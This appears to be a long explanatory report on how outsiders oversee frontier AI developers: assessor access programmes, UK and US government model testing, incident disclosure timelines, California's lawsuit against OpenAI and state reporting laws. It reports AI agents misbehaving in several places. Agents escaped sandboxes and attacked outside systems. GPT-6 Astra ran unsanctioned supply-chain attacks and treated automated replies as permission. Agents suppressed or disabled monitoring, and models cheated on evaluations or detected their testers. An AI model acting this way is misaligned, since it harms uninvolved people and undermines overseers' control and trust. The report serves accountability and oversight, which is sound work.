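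OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in a much better position. It received the researchers' letter and can demand the investigation file. Its members could see whether OpenAI had authorised the conversations with Greenblatt, and what evidence there was that anyone passed on a secret. This would be a bit like checking Altman's claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements against the safety panel's records. Judging whether a technical detail was sensitive would be harder, but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have the expertise to do it.

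The letter's three recommendations were that OpenAI honour its pledge to embed assessors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI agreed with all three. But Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know them cannot be sure what to avoid. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

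### Anthropic's programme

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning a model's internal design, remain off limits. Anthropic considers architecture especially likely to leak, but it can also affect a model's safety. Balesni and Korbak worried that new architectures would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch. METR might still notice such a change from a model's behaviour, but would find it harder to anticipate.

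Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system with three tiers:

- Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
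- The second tier comes with more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that the assessors can challenge publicly.
- METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

Anthropic starts new assessors on stricter terms because it does not yet know whether it can trust them with its secrets. But this also makes the newest assessors the least able to publish something the company dislikes, so readers of a first-tier report should bear in mind that Anthropic approved it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger rights after its review.

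Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners. It is also too early to say how narrow the redactions will be in practice. In METR's November assessment of research speed, which began before the announcement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public.

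### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. It will publish two reports.
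- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. A broader assessment of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, which studies how to evaluate AI systems, will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions.
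- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

thezvi thought that all four were good choices but that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That is useful to OpenAI, but an overseer shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same way as the other three.

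The agreements let assessors examine what outsiders cannot test on a public model. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run and sample versions of the model saved during it. Apollo can see the data that OpenAI trained on and the behaviour its monitors flagged. But each agreement covers a limited question. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes, among other steps, analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training might be hiding worse problems.

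As thezvi pointed out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover the company's practices. This difference matters to directors because an outsider can settle only a few questions with near certainty, such as whether staff completed the promised tests before a release.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on independence | Control over publication |
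|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models and private information from four companies | METR needed the companies to stay | Companies approved their private facts and could leave silently |
| Hugging Face inquiry | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, over six days | OpenAI set the dates and topics | OpenAI could redact; METR could flag important gaps |
| Monitoring pilot | Code, documents and some staff for three weeks | OpenAI accompanied the researchers | OpenAI could redact; the researchers could not independently disclose this |
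| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff, without model architecture | Anthropic chose the assessor | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and records for four months | OpenAI limits the scope and the interviews | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |

The critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the assessors could read the internal Slack. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside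 assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why there was any negotiation after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, those most important for checking the key safety claims. OpenAI said it expects to deepen these relationships. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

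OpenAI has a good argument that an assessor with a specific question and the right data may learn more than one with staff access but no particular question. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, also thought the projects were a reasonable first step. But the critics are right that the projects don't give assessors the access an employee has. An employee can ask any colleague what went wrong last week, and often learns about problems that no formal document covers.

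### Talking to employees

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Publishing what an employee says is even harder. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been down for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if the system's logs confirmed it. Otherwise, it would need an employee attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

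A rule like this makes sense because employees can be mistaken or pass on second-hand claims, as Sutskever did in his memo about Altman. An attestation also commits the company to a specific statement, which a regulator or court could later compare with the records.

But the company can confirm or reject evidence against itself. By asking for an attestation, Apollo also shows OpenAI what it has heard and, if only two engineers were on duty that weekend, more or less reveals who talked. After the October dismissals, the engineer might prefer to say nothing. Apollo would then have no refusal to report, and readers could not tell that anything was missing.

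The list of approved employees helps the people on it by making clear that they have permission to speak. Korbak thought talking to METR was his job, and says he lost his position because of how he did it. In their letter, the three researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The November terms do some of this for approved staff. They are much less help to an employee who is not on the list and has seen something worrying, because the assessor has to involve OpenAI before hearing the details.

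## Government institutes that test the models themselves

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous capabilities, often before public release. Their results give ministers and officials evidence that the companies did not write. But the companies supply most of the models, and do so by agreement.

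### How the institutes get access

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is not a regulator, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

AISI started by recruiting experts in the field. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 new researchers, and by May its technical team had more than 30 people. Their expertise lets AISI design its own tests instead of commenting on a company's.

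CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. In 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI promised it early access to a new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

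On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and officials need to know whether it can in case someone gets around the refusal. AISI also tests such versions, and it reads transcripts of what a model did and how it reasoned. In July 2026 it described trying to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

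AISI publishes many of its results under its own name, including some that embarrass the company concerned. When it reported on its April and May tests, it didn't explain what a company can ask it to remove, though METR now usually explains this. NIST's May announcement contains no promise to publish CAISI's results.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April and May

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

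Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. AISI's results were useful in this dispute because the institute had no model to sell, and they supported the claim of a large advance.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI also limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so a better-funded attacker might achieve more with it.

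In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That is twice the earlier version's success rate, but with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version could not finish it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

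AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warned that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. A minister who used the April result in June would have been relying on a test of an older version.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones as well. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in the results AISI published in May. A government that tests several companies' models can compare them, which a company's directors usually can't do.

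### GPT-6 Astra's conduct, September

AISI's next major result came from simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before OpenAI released the model. AISI watched whether Astra would attack targets outside the tests without being asked. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

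These tests involved no real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, and that AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. AISI wanted to measure what Astra would attempt if nothing stopped it.

Some of the 29.2% is open to interpretation. Astra often requested permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Unclear instructions cannot explain the whole problem, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

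The result is awkward for OpenAI, whose *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI had some evidence for that claim, including tests of whether a model would attack the security systems around it, in which Astra did much better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, that produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

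OpenAI's claim about the overall rate and AISI's finding can both be true, because a model may behave better in most settings and much worse in one. But a director who heard only OpenAI's claim would not know about the exception, which could harm people with no connection to OpenAI.

On 9 September, six days after first publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. AISI published its own post on 28 September, after Socket had already discussed the finding.

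AISI thought the main weakness of its test was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could raise or lower the figure, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks someone is watching. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### A hardened network, December

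The earlier ranges had become too easy, so AISI spent five months designing a harder one called Zero Energy, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a research company's network with strong security controls. The models had to gain control of an administrator's account, and AISI deliberately planted no route to that goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and all 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. This is much firmer evidence than 3 out of 10. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78% for this network under these conditions.

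The conditions made the task easier. AISI made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. AISI plans to fix the error and run separate tests from outside and inside the network.

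OpenAI had rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report, reports AISI's view that the models' behaviour supported this rating. AISI could check this capability judgement by getting the models to do something difficult. But AISI had disabled the safeguards, so it could not check OpenAI's safety judgement. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter protections.

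| UK test | Company claim it bears on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April and May | Supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance in hacking ability | Whether the model could beat active defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Contradicts, in one setting, OpenAI's claim that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol | Astra's overall rate, and its behaviour outside a simulation |
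| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Supports OpenAI's Critical rating | Whether the released safeguards are strong enough |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December | Fits OpenAI's judgement that Sol is below Critical | Whether Sol would succeed with better tools or more attempts |

AISI also tests safeguards. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, said every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time AISI staff needed to find a universal bypass had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. Such tests can refute a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, but they are much less useful for estimating how many criminals will.

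AISI cannot check most claims about training and internal use by testing a model. It can see that a finished model misbehaves, but not whether training rewarded the misbehaviour. It also could not have checked Anthropic's August estimate of its own research speed by testing Claude, because that estimate depended on company records. AISI's work on internal monitors goes beyond testing finished models, but it requires a company to grant access.

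### From the testers to the prime minister

The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them, and then said publicly, the day before publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, responded to the findings by advising organisations to take offline any systems they cannot protect and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

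Governments can sensibly use tests of closed models with the safeguards off as an early warning of what other models may soon be able to do. The public version of Astra may refuse to attack a hospital, but another developer may soon release a similarly capable model with weaker protections. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

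But GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its evidence. The evidence helped the government prepare the country for a model that OpenAI had already decided to release. AISI's formal role is to inform such decisions, and the government said AISI's 2025 report on AI trends was not meant to make policy recommendations.

### Did the US government clear GPT-5.6?

Several news outlets reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after official clearance. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, for example, later wrote that OpenAI had released the model with the authorities' approval. If these reports are right, CAISI's tests would carry far more weight than AISI's.

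OpenAI said in June 2026 that it was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. It would start with customers the government had approved, Washenko (2026) reported on 25 June in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. There were about 20 of these customers, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*.

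The evidence for the approval is weaker. Axios, citing one unnamed person, reported on 7 July that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. In a story carried by CNA, *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, Reuters said that it could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI, the White House and the department had not immediately responded. Some later articles presented the approval as fact but added little new evidence. OpenAI planned its wide release for 9 July, which is consistent with the Axios report but also with a looser understanding between OpenAI and the government.

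The launch therefore probably depended on the government's agreement, but it is much less clear that it depended on CAISI's test results. The press accounts give no scores or standard that the model had to meet, and they do not establish whether OpenAI changed anything in response. Officials may have found a problem and had it fixed, found nothing serious, or become more comfortable after the meetings. Outsiders know that the model was approved but not on what basis, much like OpenAI's old board when Altman told it what the safety panel had decided.

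The US had no settled licensing system. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* says officials were deciding case by case, and that OpenAI wanted clearer guidelines under President Trump's recent executive order on AI. The administration had "encouraged" a phased launch, and OpenAI had reason to take that seriously because in June the Commerce Department had reportedly blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction on Fable around the start of July.

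Political relations can also affect a case-by-case system. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a September blog post, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later, according to the same post, a Pentagon official still called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Neither remark was a finding about what a model could do. Lutnick directs the department that contains CAISI, so it would help if CAISI published its technical findings separately from the department's decision.

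US officials were also among the first testers of GPT-6 Astra, according to the post, but early access doesn't give them a say over the release.

### What weakens the institutes' evidence

Because access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a result can offer its next model later or for fewer days, so an institute has the same reason as METR to be tactful. AISI's September post is some evidence that AISI does not soften its findings, since it compared OpenAI's newest flagship unfavourably with two older models. However, the public cannot compare the post with any findings that AISI decided not to publish.

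The institutes don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models. In 2026 they jointly assessed one called Kimi K3 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed US models. But most of the strongest models are closed, so the institutes still need permission to test those.

Testers also have limited time. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 widely two weeks after the first reports of its limited launch, and GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours each. Testers can run several copies at once, but they still have to read the transcripts to check for cheating, which AISI says it has found in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

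AISI expected the Zero Energy test to remain useful for months, but the models solved it as soon as AISI tried them on it. A government may therefore need to start building its next test before it knows what the next model can do.

A model may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source AI agent, running in an environment meant to be isolated, had identified AISI by name and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. Government testers therefore face evaluation awareness, as companies do.

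Government testers make mistakes too. According to OpenAI, AISI gave agents live internet access during a cybersecurity exercise in July without telling them clearly how they could use it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to its security.

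The people who can run these tests well have often worked for the companies that build the models, or may do so later. Paul Christiano, for instance, had to recuse himself from all of CAISI's model evaluations when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Former company staff know where a weak test is likely to miss a problem. But a tester who hopes to be hired by a company has a reason not to annoy it. Public rules on recusal and on taking jobs with developers would reduce this risk without excluding the people who understand the work.

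### Classified tests

CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the US government may take part. For some dangers, these tests could produce better evidence than a company can. If the information needed to check a model's answer about a weapon is secret, a company's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, but government specialists can compare it with what they know.

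The public cannot check a classified finding. Company directors without security clearance may not be able to read it either, so they might have to decide whether to release a model knowing only whether officials were concerned. Outside scientists cannot catch mistakes such as using questions that were too easy or testing the wrong version of the model.

CAISI could still publish the dates of a classified test, the model version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how confident the testers were in their conclusion. These details would not normally reveal how to build a weapon. A director or legislator could then notice, for example, that the test took place before a major update, and ask a cleared official whether anyone had repeated it.

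## What governments were told about the 2026 incidents, and what the law requires

Government institutes test a model when a company hands it over. The serious incidents of 2026 happened at other times, while companies were training models or running their own tests, and officials depended mainly on the companies to tell them. Some laws now require companies to report incidents, but many incidents fall outside these laws, and the reporting deadlines start only when the company notices the incident.

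### When companies knew and when governments knew

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of the access and 84 days after it happened.

Better monitoring shortens the first of these two delays, but a reporting deadline can shorten only the second. OpenAI may have had a good reason for part of the second delay, since it had to work out what the agent had done. But even a two-line warning would have let Australian officials check their own logs and look for how the agent got in.

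Descriptions of what the agent reached vary. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) calls the target a health statistics portal. California, which sued OpenAI in November, refers to foreign government databases storing sensitive health information. Losing unpublished statistics is much less serious than losing patients' records. Australian officials can probably best check OpenAI's account of what the agent reached, because they run the system and should have its logs.

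Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI dates its own discovery to 20 July and announced its role the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Governments therefore knew of OpenAI's role by 21 July at the latest.

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, and that the earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. When its staff first noticed determines how much of the delay counts against Anthropic's candour and how much against its monitoring.

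OpenAI was much quicker in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes and made it public by the 25th. But California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

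| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | Public, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Public, 30 July |
| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | Within minutes | Public, by 25 September |

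Four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, alleging that other public bodies were also affected. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data. The groups cite press reports that attribute the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents to Anthropic's models. They also allege that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events, but that count may include trivial events as well as serious breaches.

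### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has yet ruled on any of them.

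The first of the state's two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it did not follow its own policies.

The second claim is public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim does not depend on whether OpenAI misled anyone. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

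OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and this figure attracted the most attention. OpenAI identified these cases itself, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent reaching a website it should not have been able to reach.

OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had left more than 50 out of its public reports. It may have had a sensible threshold for which incidents were serious enough to report. A list of the date, target and harm done for each incident would let officials judge that threshold with little technical knowledge.

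Bonta says he does not have such a list. In September, his office began a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

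The state's evidence about what happened inside OpenAI therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own statements. Apart from the alleged admission, the complaint includes these claims:

- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.
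- Groups of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.
- A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

California also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. Proving this would require internal records, because OpenAI's public reports describe what its monitors caught or missed but rarely what staff decided not to monitor.

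OpenAI made the lawsuit easier to write by publishing its findings. Bonta would have had less to quote if the company had searched less thoroughly for incidents or had not disclosed them. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result, which is one reason to make reporting compulsory for all of them.

### OpenAI's answer

Myrow reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have chosen which incidents to cover in its briefings and refused to hand over details of the rest.

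*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI pointed to its detailed technical report, a separate independent report, stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. The independent report is less useful for understanding the wider pattern, because OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The Medicare access fell eight days outside that period.

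OpenAI also told reporters that it had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disagrees, and cites the Australian portal incident. An overseer might reasonably worry more about the portal incident because OpenAI took far longer to find it, even though it was smaller, with one agent visiting a portal compared with about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack.

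The company's other main point was that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosure in July gives this some support and weakens Bonta's claim that the attack resulted from a culture peculiar to OpenAI. But the disclosure also helps the state, because if every large developer knows that agents escape from test environments, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack.

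California wants the judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if it counted each misleading statement or each affected customer separately. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

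### What a court can make a company hand over

A regulator's informal request depends on the company's goodwill. The company decides which documents are relevant and how to describe them, and may face no penalty for an answer with little detail. Many of the briefings and voluntary reports described so far work this way, as did Bonta's review of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

An investigative subpoena is stronger because the company has a legal duty to answer it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from a deceptive-trade investigation, orders OpenAI to appear on a set date with specified documents. The order came from the attorney general's chief counsel, although it is worded like a judge's. California's attorney general can also issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but if a company refuses or hands over too little, he has to ask a court to enforce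 it.

A lawsuit adds discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses. A judge settles disputes about what is relevant. Anyone who disobeys the judge's orders risks fines or contempt of court, and in California the judge can treat a disputed fact as proven against a party that withholds evidence about it.

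Discovery could settle some questions in this case quite easily. Alert logs would show when OpenAI's monitoring first detected each incident, and internal messages would show who knew and when. The state could then compare OpenAI's list of incidents with the records behind it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery in Musk's lawsuit produced a fuller account of the 2023 dismissal.

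A court can also protect secrets better than a public report can. The judge can restrict sensitive documents to the lawyers and their experts, so OpenAI would find it harder to refuse to give the state anything because of the risk of leaks. The company could still withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and that protection may extend to part of any internal investigation that lawyers ran.

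But discovery is slow, and the state would need experts to interpret what it received. The evidence on 80 incidents could be far larger than the transcripts that the Hugging Face investigators struggled to read. Myrow also points out that a settlement before trial could keep much of it from the public. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. The demand should stop anyone from deleting the records, though it doesn't yet give those states a right to read them.

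### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to get information to officials earlier than a lawsuit would, since a lawsuit comes after the harm. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

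The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

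A model could therefore break into a government database and copy everything in it without triggering a report. Lawmakers set a high threshold for reporting because an office that received a report on every misbehaving agent might overlook the important ones. But the law mostly leaves out near misses, which are often the best warning of a disaster.

Large developers must also send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are valuable because many of the 2026 incidents involved models at work inside the companies. But a company can only report what it knows, so a summary written in July could not have mentioned the Medicare access.

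The law does not let the emergency office demand a model for testing or search a company's logs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. He would first have to find out about the violation. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders normally cannot learn whether a company filed one.

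The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The two laws it cites let him challenge conduct that caused no deaths. The allegation about monitoring would fit SB 53's rule on published frameworks, though even that might be disputed. California accuses OpenAI of departing from its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI issued a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May to satisfy Californian and EU rules.

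### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to these incidents. Its definitions closely follow California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report. That period starts once a company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report during a long internal investigation.

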